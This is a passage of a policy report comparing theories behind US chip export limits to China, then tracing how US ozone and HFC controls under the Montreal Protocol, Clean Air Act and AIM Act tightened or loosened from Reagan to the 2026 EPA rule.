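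The theories can disagree about a sale even when both sides accept the same facts. Suppose Nvidia sells 100,000 H200s to Chinese companies, which then cancel orders for 20,000 Huawei chips that are half as fast. China gains the computing power of 90,000 H200s:

100,000 − (20,000 × 0.5) = 90,000

Supporters of denial would refuse the sale because of those 90,000 chips, while supporters of dependence would approve it because Huawei has lost 20,000 orders and more Chinese developers are writing software for Nvidia's chips. Better data on Huawei's output would change the numbers, but officials would still have to judge which of the two effects matters more.

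| Chip | Denial theory | Dependence theory |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Refuse, because it adds capacity for running models | Sell, while Chinese developers still prefer it to domestic chips |
| H200 | Refuse more firmly, because it is also good for training | Sell, because it competes better with Huawei and is still behind the best American chips |
| Blackwell | Refuse | Hold back, unless older chips no longer keep Chinese customers |

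A faster chip is more dangerous under the denial theory but more useful under the dependence theory, up to the point where it threatens the American lead. This helps explain how officials who had defended H20 sales by arguing that the chip was weak could approve a much stronger one a few months later. Under the dependence theory, the limit also has to rise as Huawei's chips improve, because Nvidia has to offer better ones to keep its customers.

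The ZTE case shows a second problem with keeping Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. ZTE depended on them so heavily that a ban stopped its business within weeks, but the ban also gave every other Chinese company a reason to look for suppliers at home. The H20 halt did the same in 2025. Because each cutoff gives customers more reason to become less dependent, the theory works best if the United States hardly ever uses the leverage that dependence is supposed to provide.

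Denial has its own weakness, because Chinese developers can get around some of the controls. Computing power rented abroad could make up a quarter of China's total AI capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to an Institute for Progress estimate that Singh cites in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. If developers can rent or smuggle the chips they need, a ban costs Nvidia sales and achieves less than its supporters expect. Supporters can answer that the solution is better enforcement, and the November 2026 rule follows that reasoning.

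China's shortage of chips supports the denial theory for now, but officials do not have to prove either theory before acting on it. ECRA lets them reverse a decision without explaining to a court what has changed, so policy can shift when a different adviser persuades the president.

In November 2025, two weeks before Trump made the H200 decision, Lutnick said it was "right on the desk of Donald Trump", with Huang wanting to sell the chips and "an enormous number of other people" urging Trump to think hard about it.

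The advisers' general attitudes to China were a poor guide to what they would recommend about a particular chip. Lutnick favoured selling the H20 but opposed Blackwell sales. Bessent praised the H20 revenue deal in August 2025 as a model for other companies, and 15 months later he was pressing Commerce to blacklist Megaspeed. His two positions are compatible, since a licensed sale to a known buyer differs from smuggling.

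### The refusal to sell Blackwell

Throughout these reversals, the administration never licensed Blackwell chips for China. For months before the Busan meeting, Trump suggested that he might allow a weaker version of Blackwell, and Nvidia was waiting for approval to sell one. Rubio, Lutnick and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer opposed allowing it. After the trip, Trump said that the United States did not give that chip to other people.

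He kept to that position when he approved the H200, and the January 2026 rule left Blackwell under a presumption of denial. In Shenzhen that November, he again distinguished between the most advanced chips and the older ones that American companies could sell. The licence requirement for advanced chips, in place since 2022, also remained.

The refusal to allow Blackwell sales to China had no special legal protection. BIS could have moved Blackwell to case-by-case review as quickly as it moved the H200. The refusal lasted because it was acceptable both to those who wanted to limit China's computing power and to those who wanted China to depend on American chips that were good but not the best. Trump's senior advisers had no such agreement about the H20 or the H200.

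That agreement may not last, because the dependence theory justifies withholding only the newest chips. Nvidia is now selling Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, so Blackwell is one generation behind, as the H200 was when Trump approved it. Trump still says that China should not have Blackwell, but the reasoning behind the H200 decision would now support selling it.

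## How did ozone controls tighten under presidents of both parties?

Between 1987 and 2022, every US president from Ronald Reagan to Joe Biden signed, ratified or helped negotiate a stricter limit on ozone-depleting chemicals or the gases that replaced them. The Montreal Protocol at first required countries only to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, but within five years its members had agreed to stop using them. The United States did not always support tighter controls. Officials in several administrations resisted new limits, and American farmers won large exemptions for a pesticide. In 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) loosened its rules on equipment that uses HFCs, the most recent family of substitutes, but kept the national cap on HFC supply.

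### The ozone problem and the 1987 limits

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet-B radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. For decades, manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, and as solvents, because they are cheap, non-flammable and very stable. Because they are so stable, CFCs reach the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), then loses it to a loose oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). The chlorine can then react again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described the danger in 1974. In 1985, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring.

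The 1987 Protocol limited five CFCs and three halons (bromine-based gases for fighting fires) without banning any of them. Industrialised countries had to hold their CFC consumption at its 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 percent from July 1998. They had to freeze halon consumption from 1992. The treaty defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and also limited production a little more loosely. It weighted each gas by its power to destroy ozone, so a tonne of CFC-113 counted as 0.8 tonnes of CFC-11, and a country could choose which gases to cut first. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals had ten more years to comply.

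### Reagan: a treaty over his own officials' objections

The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, under President Carter, and EPA was considering wider limits when Reagan took office. His first appointees let that plan lapse. EPA resumed serious work on the issue in the mid-1980s, after the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued to force a decision. By November 1986, the State Department had approved a negotiating position that called for a freeze, followed by cuts of up to 95 percent.

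Officials at the Interior Department, the White House science office and the budget office then tried to weaken it, questioning the evidence and the cost. In May 1987, newspapers reported that Interior Secretary Donald Hodel favoured hats, sunglasses and sun cream as an alternative to strict controls. Hodel said the reports misrepresented him, but the ridicule hurt his side. In June, the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution urging Reagan to seek a strong treaty. Secretary of State George Shultz and EPA's head, Lee Thomas, also wanted deep cuts, and the president's economic advisers concluded that preventing skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost. Reagan sided with them.

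The 50 percent cut was a compromise with the European Community, which had wanted much weaker limits. The United States signed the treaty on 16 September 1987. The Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0 on 14 March 1988, and Reagan ratified it in April. Between the Senate vote and ratification, a NASA-led panel reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont, the largest CFC maker, said it would stop producing the chemicals.

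### George H. W. Bush: from a cut to a ban

In March 1989, Bush backed ending CFC production by 2000, a day after the European Community agreed to do the same. The protocol's parties adopted that date in London in June 1990. They also agreed to end halons and carbon tetrachloride by 2000 and methyl chloroform, a cleaning solvent, by 2005.

A dispute over funding put the London meeting at risk. Developing countries, including China and India, wanted help paying for substitutes before they would accept limits. The Bush White House, with chief of staff John Sununu leading on the issue, opposed a new fund because it feared setting a precedent for climate talks. It dropped its opposition in June, shortly before the meeting, after other governments and American companies objected. The new Multilateral Fund had $160 million for its first three years, with up to $80 million more if China and India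 joined.

That autumn, Congress wrote the phase-out into domestic law with the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which passed the Senate 89 to 10 and the House 401 to 25. The law set yearly limits on CFC production, ending in a ban in 2000. Since January 1990, CFC makers and importers had also paid a federal tax of $1.37 per pound, which made substitutes relatively cheaper.

In early February 1992, NASA scientists reported record levels of ozone-destroying chlorine over the northern United States, Canada and Europe. Within days, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a faster phase-out, and Bush announced that the country would end nearly all CFC production by the close of 1995. That November, in Copenhagen, the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted the same deadline for all industrialised countries. They did so through an adjustment to the schedule, which binds every party without new ratification.

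| Agreement | Cuts in CFC consumption, from 1986 levels | Consumption allowed in 1996 | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 20% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 | 80% | None |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997 | 50% | 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994 | Zero, apart from essential uses | 1996 |

The table covers industrialised countries. In London, developing countries accepted an end date of 2010 and kept it. The essential uses included asthma inhalers, which American companies continued to fill with CFCs for more than a decade.

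Copenhagen also added controls on HCFCs and methyl bromide. Manufacturers were adopting HCFCs in place of CFCs. HCFCs destroy much less ozone, but still some, so industrialised countries agreed to phase them out by 2030. The parties agreed only to a freeze on methyl bromide, a gas that farmers pump into soil to kill pests.

### Clinton: new limits and an attempt to undo old ones

By the time Bill Clinton took office, the main difficulty was carrying out existing commitments. In late 1993, EPA asked DuPont to keep making CFCs through 1995, a year longer than the company had planned, because the agency expected a shortage for servicing car air conditioners. The request stayed within the treaty's limits, but it put motorists' needs ahead of ending production sooner.

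The most direct attack came from the new Republican majority in the House. In 1995, Tom DeLay of Texas, the majority whip and a former pest-control businessman, introduced a bill to repeal the ozone provisions of the Clean Air Act. John Doolittle of California proposed a smaller change, delaying the end of CFC production from 1996 to 2000. Both doubted that the science justified the cost, and in September they testified at a House hearing on that question. Three weeks later, Molina, Rowland and Paul Crutzen won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on ozone. Neither bill became law, and the ban took effect on schedule on 1 January 1996.

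The timing of DeLay's bill probably mattered as much as the prize. When he introduced it, manufacturers had spent years redesigning refrigerators and car air conditioners, and new cars no longer used CFCs. Repeal would have hurt the companies that had moved first. It would also have put the United States in breach of the treaty unless the country withdrew, and Clinton could have vetoed the bill.

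The treaty's member countries kept adding limits. In Montreal in September 1997, industrialised countries moved their phase-out of methyl bromide forward from 2010 to 2005, and developing countries agreed to phase it out by 2015. All members also agreed to license imports and exports of controlled chemicals, because smugglers had been shipping CFCs into countries that had banned them. In Beijing in December 1999, they extended the HCFC limits to cover production as well as consumption, and banned bromochloromethane, a new ozone-depleting solvent.

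The United States had pressed other countries to end methyl bromide use by 2001, the date already set by its own law. When they chose 2005 instead, Congress adopted the later date in an October 1998 amendment, which also barred EPA from setting a stricter deadline than the treaty's. Clinton signed it as part of a large spending bill. American growers had argued that under the 2001 deadline, Mexican competitors would keep using a pesticide that they could not. That was a fair complaint about the 2001 date, but it did not explain why American growers needed so much methyl bromide after 2005.

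### George W. Bush: large exemptions and a faster HCFC phase-out

The treaty allows continued use of methyl bromide where farmers have no technically and economically feasible alternative. For 2005, the first year of the phase-out, the United States obtained exemptions for about 9,550 tonnes, or 37 percent of the 25,500 tonnes it had used in 1991. This was more than the treaty's limit for the previous two years, which had capped US consumption at 30 percent of the 1991 level. However, the parties required some of the exempted gas to come from stockpiles instead of new production.

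Those exemptions, which went mainly to growers of tomatoes, strawberries and peppers, were bigger than those of all other industrialised countries combined. They were legal, since the treaty's parties voted to grant them, but the Bush administration had pushed hard for amounts that many governments thought excessive. Growers eventually adopted substitutes, and the American exemptions shrank year by year to about 1 percent of the 1991 level in 2016, the last year the country used them.

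During the same presidency, the United States led a push for tighter HCFC limits. In March 2007, it was among several countries that proposed faster cuts, and it argued partly from climate change, because HCFCs are strong greenhouse gases. The parties agreed in Montreal that September:

- Industrialised countries would cut HCFC consumption by 75 percent by 2010, up from 65 percent, and end it by 2020 apart from a small allowance for servicing old equipment.
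- Developing countries would freeze consumption in 2013 instead of 2016 and end it by 2030 instead of 2040, with a similar allowance until 2040.

Bush supported the HCFC deal even though he had rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2001. The United States was already due to phase out HCFCs on nearly the same schedule, so the new commitments fell mostly on developing countries. American companies with substitutes ready to sell could expect to benefit.

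### Obama: a treaty on ozone takes on the climate

HFCs, which replaced HCFCs in many uses, do not directly harm ozone, but some warm the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. The Obama administration joined Canada and Mexico in proposing to bring HFCs under the Protocol. China and India resisted for years. A meeting between Obama and Xi Jinping in California in June 2013 eased the deadlock, and the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016.

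Under the Kigali Amendment, most industrialised countries must cut HFCs by 85 percent by 2036. China and most developing countries have until 2045 to cut by 80 percent, and a smaller group that includes India has until 2047 to cut by 85 percent. Full compliance could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to a projection reported in KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

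An amendment, unlike an adjustment, binds only the countries that ratify it. Obama had three months left in office when countries adopted the Kigali Amendment, and he did not send it to the Senate.

### Trump's first term: no treaty, but a statute

Trump did not send the Kigali Amendment to the Senate either, and it took effect in January 2019 without the United States. In August 2017, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had ruled that EPA could not use its power over ozone-depleting chemicals to make companies replace HFCs they had already adopted. EPA responded in 2018 by suspending all the HFC limits in the rule at issue, including parts the court had left in place. Two years later, the court struck down the suspension because EPA had not consulted the public first.

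Congress settled the question of authority in December 2020. The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act (AIM Act) orders EPA to cut the production and consumption of HFCs by 85 percent by 2036, in steps:

| Period | HFC supply allowed, as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 90% |
| 2024–2028 | 60% |
| 2029–2033 | 30% |
| 2034–2035 | 20% |
| 2036 onwards | 15% |

The bill had sponsors in both parties, led by the Republican John Kennedy of Louisiana and the Democrat Tom Carper of Delaware, and support from chemical and equipment makers. Trump signed it as part of a package that also funded the government and pandemic relief, so his signature is poor evidence that he wanted HFC limits. Still, the limits became law, on the same schedule as a treaty he had left unratified.

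### Biden: the Senate approves Kigali

Biden sent the Kigali Amendment to the Senate in November 2021, five years after Obama's negotiators had agreed to it. Senators approved it on 21 September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. They also told the State Department to propose ending China's treatment as a developing country under the Protocol. Since the AIM Act already required the same cuts, ratification changed little for American companies at home.

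In October 2023, EPA went beyond shrinking the national supply of HFCs and restricted their use in more than 40 kinds of product, as the AIM Act allows. The limits are expressed as global warming potential (GWP), which compares the warming from a kilogram of a gas with that from a kilogram of carbon dioxide.

EPA began to retreat from some of these limits under Biden. Air-conditioning companies warned that builders would be left with units they could no longer install, and EPA gave them more time that December. In June 2024, the agency agreed to reconsider other parts of the rule at the request of industry groups, according to Mondaq's *EPA Finalizes Changes To "Technology Transitions" Provisions Of The AIM Act*.

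### Trump's second term: EPA reopens the HFC rules

The second Trump administration took the reconsideration much further. EPA announced it in March 2025 as part of a wider programme of deregulation and proposed new limits that October. It also promised not to pursue violations involving newly made shipping containers that cool below −35°C until it finished a rule on them or 1 January 2026, whichever came first. These containers carry blood plasma and some medicines.

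The agency published the final rule, EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026), on 26 May 2026. These are its main changes for new equipment:

| Equipment | 2023 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket refrigeration | GWP limit of 150 or 300 from 2027 | 1,400 until 2032, then 150 or 300 |
| Smaller shop systems with remote condensing units | 150 or 300 from 2026 | 1,400 until 2032, then 150 or 300 |
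| Cold storage warehouses | 150 or 300 from 2026 | 700 until 2032, then 150 or 300 |
| Certain chillers for making semiconductors | Limits from 2026 or 2028 | Limits from 2030 |
| Home air conditioners made or imported before 2025 | Deadline for installation | No deadline |

Supermarkets can also expand an existing system's cooling capacity by up to 15 percent without meeting the limits for new systems. National Law Review's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule* (2026) notes that the 15 percent is a total for the system's whole life, so a store cannot claim it again at each refit.

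The rule did not change the AIM Act's supply cap. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), EPA accepted that it must meet its duties under the act unless Congress changes the law. EPA had more freedom over equipment because the act requires the cuts in supply but says only that EPA "may" restrict uses.

The two controls now conflict. The cap counts HFCs by their warming effect, so a kilogram with a GWP of 1,400 uses up about nine times as much of the national supply as a kilogram with a GWP of 150. In 2029, the cap will fall from 60 percent of the baseline to 30 percent. For three years after that, supermarkets will still be able to install systems that run on higher-GWP gases, and those systems will need refills for many years.

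HARDI (2026), a trade association of heating and cooling distributors, cites EPA's projection that the delays will raise US refrigerant prices by 12 to 24 percent by 2029. Because the cap limits total supply, loosening the equipment limits should increase HFC use less than it otherwise would. However, EPA lists possible extra emissions among the rule's costs and does not quantify them.

EPA justified the rule mainly by the cost of food. It estimated savings of $976 million between 2026 and 2050 at a 3 percent discount rate, mostly for supermarkets, and expected shops to pass nearly all of that on to customers. This comes to $56 million a year, or roughly 17 cents per American. The estimate leaves out the effect of higher refrigerant prices on other buyers. HARDI adds that the refrigeration limits had not yet taken effect when EPA proposed to relax them, so they could not have caused the rise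 in grocery prices. EPA has a stronger case on semiconductors, where it feared that the old deadlines would stop some American production, and on the unsold air conditioners, where HARDI supported the change.

### Where the 2026 rule stands

The rule has been in force since 27 July 2026, and opponents are challenging it in the D.C. Circuit. Climate Litigation Database's *Heating, Air-Conditioning & Refrigeration Distributors International v. EPA* lists five petitions:

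- HARDI and two contractors' associations sued on 24 June over the limits for supermarkets, smaller shops and cold storage.
- The Air-Conditioning, Heating, and Refrigeration Institute, which represents manufacturers, and another trade group sued the next day over the limits for supermarkets and smaller shops.
- The Natural Resources Defense Council sued on 20 July.
- Eighteen states, the District of Columbia and New York City sued on 21 July.
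- Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia manufacturer, and a trade association sued on 24 July over the cold storage limits.

Alta is the only one of them that wants looser limits. Vice President JD Vance visited the company in August 2025. According to McKenna (2026), in *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*, Alta complained on 11 November that EPA had not gone far enough.

The manufacturers say that they invested heavily to meet the 2023 limits and cannot recover the money if customers keep buying older designs. They also object on procedural grounds, because the AIM Act requires equipment rules to wait a year before taking effect and EPA put this one into force in about 60 days. *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback* (Cheuk, 2026) reports that the two manufacturers' groups asked the court in August to speed up the case, with argument by December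 and a ruling as early as 2027. They said that without a faster schedule, the objection about timing might become moot before the judges reached it.

The AIM Act itself looks safer than the equipment rule. In June 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear a separate challenge to EPA's powers, which left in place a ruling that upheld how the agency carries out the act (Kurt, 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*).

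### How steady was the tightening?

The treaty's schedule tightened steadily. The parties brought forward the final deadlines for CFCs, halons, methyl bromide and HCFCs, in some cases more than once, and did not push them back. They also kept adding chemicals to the treaty's controls. KT Press puts the worldwide phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5 percent. The record on HFCs is much shorter, but the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all parties have met their first targets.

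The US complied well with the treaty, helped by generous exemptions. It ended CFC production on time, except for permitted uses, and later phased out HCFCs faster than the treaty first required. It also followed the rules on methyl bromide, but used exemptions to keep the banned pesticide in its fields from 2005 to 2016. The 2026 equipment rule does not break the Kigali Amendment either, since the amendment limits how much HFC a country produces and consumes, not which refrigerators may contain it.

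American enthusiasm was much less steady. The dates of ratification show how it faded after the early 1990s:

| Agreement | Adopted | US ratification |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | September 1987, Reagan | April 1988, Reagan |
| London Amendment | June 1990, George H. W. Bush | December 1991, George H. W. Bush |
| Copenhagen Amendment | November 1992, George H. W. Bush | March 1994, Clinton |
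| Montreal Amendment | September 1997, Clinton | October 2003, George W. Bush |
| Beijing Amendment | December 1999, Clinton | October 2003, George W. Bush |
| Kigali Amendment | October 2016, Obama | October 2022, Biden |

The United States took seven months to ratify the original treaty and six years to ratify Kigali, but it ratified every amendment. Four of the six agreements in the table (the Copenhagen, Montreal, Beijing and Kigali amendments) took effect in the United States only because a later president supported them. In two of those cases, a Republican completed the process a Democrat had begun.

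Developing countries still face the same HFC deadlines but will have less financial help in meeting them. In Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million is new, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The previous three-year total was a record $965 million, and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated the need at $1.23 billion or more.

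## What held the ozone controls in place?

A US government that wanted to loosen the ozone controls faced several obstacles. The Montreal Protocol's schedules bound every member, and an American statute set its own deadlines. Chemical companies had invested in substitutes, and the government itself estimated that the controls' benefits to the country far exceeded their costs. Officials and legislators still tried to weaken the controls, and their attempts help show which obstacles mattered. The statute withstood these attempts best, because neither an agency nor a president could undo it alone.

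### Faster schedules without ratification

Article 2.9 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lets members speed up the schedule for cutting chemicals the treaty already covers. The treaty's secretariat circulates a proposed adjustment at least six months before members meet to consider it. Members must try to agree by consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, as long as it has majority support among both developing and industrialised countries. It then binds every member, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after governments receive formal notice.

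This procedure was faster than ratification. The table compares the two. Its dates for the adjustments come from the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) and the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* and *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

| Meeting | Adjustments took effect for all members | US ratified the amendment from the same meeting |
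|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | March 1991 | December 1991 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | September 1993 | March 1994 |
| Vienna, December 1995 | August 1996 (most of them) | No amendment |

A government that dislikes an adjustment has few ways to avoid it. Article 18 forbids reservations, so it cannot join the treaty while rejecting a particular limit. The treaty does not clearly forbid members from loosening a schedule, since Article 2.9 refers to "adjustments and reductions". The schedules are safe mainly because a government that wanted weaker limits would need the same broad majority that can tighten them.

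Adjustments cannot add new chemicals, which is why the limits on HFCs needed an amendment and waited six years for US ratification.

### Trade with countries outside the treaty

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol gave countries a reason to join by restricting members' trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also had to draw up a list of products containing CFCs and ban imports of those products from non-members, unless they objected to the list. A non-member could avoid the bans only by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

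The accounting rules reinforced the export ban. Countries normally subtract exports when they calculate their consumption, but since 1993 they have not been allowed to subtract exports to non-members. If a country makes 100 tonnes of a gas and exports 30, its consumption is 70 tonnes if the buyer is a member and 100 tonnes if it isn't.

Every country now belongs to the treaty, so if the United States left and exceeded the limits, it would lose all lawful foreign trade in ozone-depleting chemicals. Losing that trade would do less harm if American factories could supply the home market, but they still could not sell those chemicals abroad. The treaty also covers developing countries' extra costs through the Multilateral Fund, which gives those countries a separate reason to stay.

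Under Article 4, a country counts as a non-member for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted. A ban on trading HCFCs with countries that had not accepted the HCFC limits was due to begin on 1 January 2004. The United States ratified the Beijing Amendment, which extended those limits to production, in October 2003, after waiting almost four years. The approaching ban probably helped get the amendment ratified, though the timing alone does not prove it. The equivalent ban for HFCs does not begin until 2033, so it put much less pressure on the United States to ratify the Kigali Amendment.

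### Regular scientific reviews

Article 6 has required members to review the controls at least every four years since 1990, using reports from panels of scientific, environmental, technical and economic experts. Members must base any adjustment on these reviews. A government that doubts the science cannot cancel the next review by itself, and to get a weaker schedule, it has to argue against a recent expert report.

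In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, presented the treaty to the Senate as an example of science serving public policy. Events in the early 1990s support his view, since countries agreed to faster deadlines shortly after new measurements of ozone loss. But the scientific reviews required by Article 6 protected the controls only because the findings kept supporting tighter limits. If scientists had found the danger smaller than they first thought, the reviews would have helped those who wanted to slow the phase-out.

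### Leaving the treaty

Article 19 lets a country give notice of withdrawal four years after it becomes subject to the first CFC limits. The withdrawal takes effect one year after the notice, or later if the country prefers. The limits began in July 1989, so the United States could have given notice in July 1993 and left in July 1994.

A year's notice would do little to stop a president determined to leave the Montreal Protocol. The United States gave notice on 27 January 2025 that it was leaving the Paris Agreement on climate change and was out exactly a year later, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*. The delay gives opponents time to organise and other governments time to bargain, but a president can ignore them. Leaving would also achieve less than a president might hope, because American companies would still have to obey American law.

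### The Clean Air Act

Congress enacted a phase-out schedule in 1990 as part of Title VI of the Clean Air Act. The schedule, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* (2015), limits each company's CFC production. The limit falls every year from 1991 to 1997, then stays level until production ends in 2000. Where the act and the Montreal Protocol conflict, "the more stringent provision shall govern", and that clause remains in the official text on GovInfo.

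The clause soon mattered, because the parties brought forward the treaty's deadlines in Copenhagen in 1992. The table shows the limits on the five original CFCs, as a percentage of 1986 production and leaving out exemptions:

| Year | Clean Air Act | Treaty after Copenhagen | Stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| 1994 | 65% | 25% | 25% |
| 1995 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 1996 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
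| 1997–1999 | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| 2000 onwards | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The act was stricter in 1993, and the treaty was stricter from 1994 on. If the treaty's members had later abandoned their schedule, American companies would still have faced the act's limits.

The act also leaves officials little room to loosen the controls. EPA must speed up the phase-out if scientific findings show that this may be necessary, if substitutes make it practicable, or if the treaty's members adopt a faster schedule. EPA has no similar power to slow the phase-out for the chemicals Congress listed in 1990, and it cannot take CFCs off the list. The president can exempt a few named gases for national security after finding that no adequate substitute is available. Each exemption must be consistent with the treaty and last no more than a year, and the president must notify Congress within 30 days.

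A government therefore has to pass a new law to remove these limits. Opponents tried in 1995, but their bills never got through Congress. Congress did loosen the act in 1998, when it postponed the methyl bromide deadline. That change dropped a limit stricter than other countries' but did not break the treaty.

### What courts would enforce

Lawsuits influenced American ozone policy before the treaty existed. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show that in 1987 the State Department expected judges to force EPA to cut American CFC production if the treaty talks failed. American companies would then face limits that their foreign competitors did not. Opponents of the treaty therefore could not assume that blocking it would prevent regulation.

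The Clean Air Act later gave judges clear limits to enforce. Officials must also follow its procedures to loosen a rule, and a court struck down EPA's suspension of HFC limits because the agency had not done so.

But judges will not enforce everything the treaty's members agree. *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 2006) concerned exemptions that let farmers keep using methyl bromide for purposes the members agreed were critical. The United States asked for about 10,000 tonnes for 2005. In March 2004, the members approved 8,942 tonnes, of which up to 7,659 could be newly made or imported and the other 1,283 had to come from stocks. Later approvals raised the year's total to about 9,550 tonnes.

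The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the environmental group that had sued over CFCs in the 1980s, argued that EPA had broken the exemption's conditions. EPA had allowed all 7,659 tonnes of new supply, although existing stocks appeared to be at least as large as the whole critical-use allowance. It had let other users draw on those stocks and had not checked whether farmers could manage with less.

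The court held that the members' decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act", and did not decide whether EPA had broken the conditions. The treaty said that members would agree on critical uses but did not set the conditions, so the judges saw it as an agreement to agree later. If the decisions were law, an international meeting could make rules for Americans without a vote in Congress or the Senate, which might be unconstitutional. The judges compared this to a fuel-saving treaty whose members later agreed on a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit, which nobody would think had changed American traffic law.

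The ruling left the treaty's main limits enforceable. The Clean Air Act's definition of the protocol includes adjustments, and both sides agreed that the disputed decisions were not adjustments. A challenger could still argue that adjustments raise the same constitutional problem, since members also adopt them without Senate approval. The government would have a stronger answer to that challenge, because Congress ordered EPA to turn faster treaty schedules into domestic regulations, and a court would be enforcing those regulations.

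NRDC also won a ruling on its right to sue that should help later plaintiffs, although it lost the case. The court had first dismissed the case because the risk to the group's members seemed trivial, but it reversed itself after considering their lifetime risk. Estimates of a person's chance of getting a nonfatal skin cancer because of the rule ran from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 129,000. NRDC had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them could expect to get cancer, which was enough to let the group sue.

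### DuPont and the market for substitutes

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs in the 1980s, but they brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. The company had long argued that the evidence did not justify more regulation, but in September 1986 it supported an international limit. It said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

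On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the scientific evidence did not show a need for dramatic reductions in CFCs. On 24 March, nine days after the NASA-led panel's report, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

CFC substitutes cost more than CFCs, so the business of selling them depended on regulation. If, for example, a pound of CFC cost $1 and a pound of its substitute cost $3, a refrigerator maker that needed 100,000 pounds a year would save $200,000 by staying with CFCs, and its customers would not notice any difference. Once DuPont had built factories for substitutes and its customers had redesigned their products, repeal would have let competitors that had stayed with CFCs undercut them.

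The same incentive can work against a control when companies have no substitute to sell. All the American producers and importers of methyl bromide supported EPA's exemptions in the 2006 case, according to their law firm, Wiley Rein & Fielding. But the makers of refrigeration equipment are now suing to keep the HFC limits that EPA loosened in 2026, because they have already paid to meet those limits. Industry support therefore depends on what companies have invested in, and is strongest some years after a control begins.

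### Did the substitutes come first?

Historians of the treaty disagree about whether governments acted because substitutes were coming or companies developed substitutes because governments acted. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), attribute DuPont's support for a ban largely to the profits it expected from more expensive chemicals. European officials had suspected during the negotiations that American companies were ahead in developing substitutes. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), argues that the controls came first and set off the rapid search for alternatives.

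Parson has the better case for 1987. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and no substitute was ready to replace CFCs in refrigerators when countries signed the treaty. The White House debate also fits his account. Opponents of the treaty warned that strict limits would penalise American industry, which would have made little sense if DuPont, the country's largest producer, had already had a replacement to sell.

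Substitutes had more influence on the later deadlines. The early limits had created a market for substitutes, which then made stricter limits cheaper to meet. By 1992, companies were confident enough in them for governments to bring forward the end of CFC production by four years. Congress had allowed for this in the Clean Air Act, which set dates before all the substitutes existed and told EPA to speed up the phase-out when new ones made that practicable.

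### What the United States stood to gain

In May 1987, the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which had been sceptical of regulation, compared the costs and benefits of the treaty options. In a memo that the National Security Archive published in 2024, the council estimated that freezing CFC use and then cutting it by 20 percent would avoid about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits about 100 times the costs. Cutting another 30 percent would avoid 78,700 more deaths, and the council thought this was probably worthwhile too.

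The freeze and 20 percent cut thus accounted for 93 percent of the deaths avoided:

992,900 ÷ (992,900 + 78,700) = 0.93

The case for the extra 30 percent was weaker, but it was still strong. If that step cost as much as everything before it, each dollar would buy about $8 of benefits:

100 × (78,700 ÷ 992,900) = 7.9

The extra cut would have failed the test only if it had cost about eight times as much as the freeze and the 20 percent cut together.

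Critics object that such estimates depend on the price put on an avoided death. *An Economic Framework For Coordinating Climate Policy With The Montreal Protocol*, a law-journal article, calls the necessary assumptions "highly contestable", particularly across countries at different stages of development. The objection is fair, but changing the price would not have reversed the council's conclusion about the first step unless the change was enormous. The council left out nonfatal cancers, cataracts and damage to anything but health, so its benefits rise or fall in line with the value of a life:

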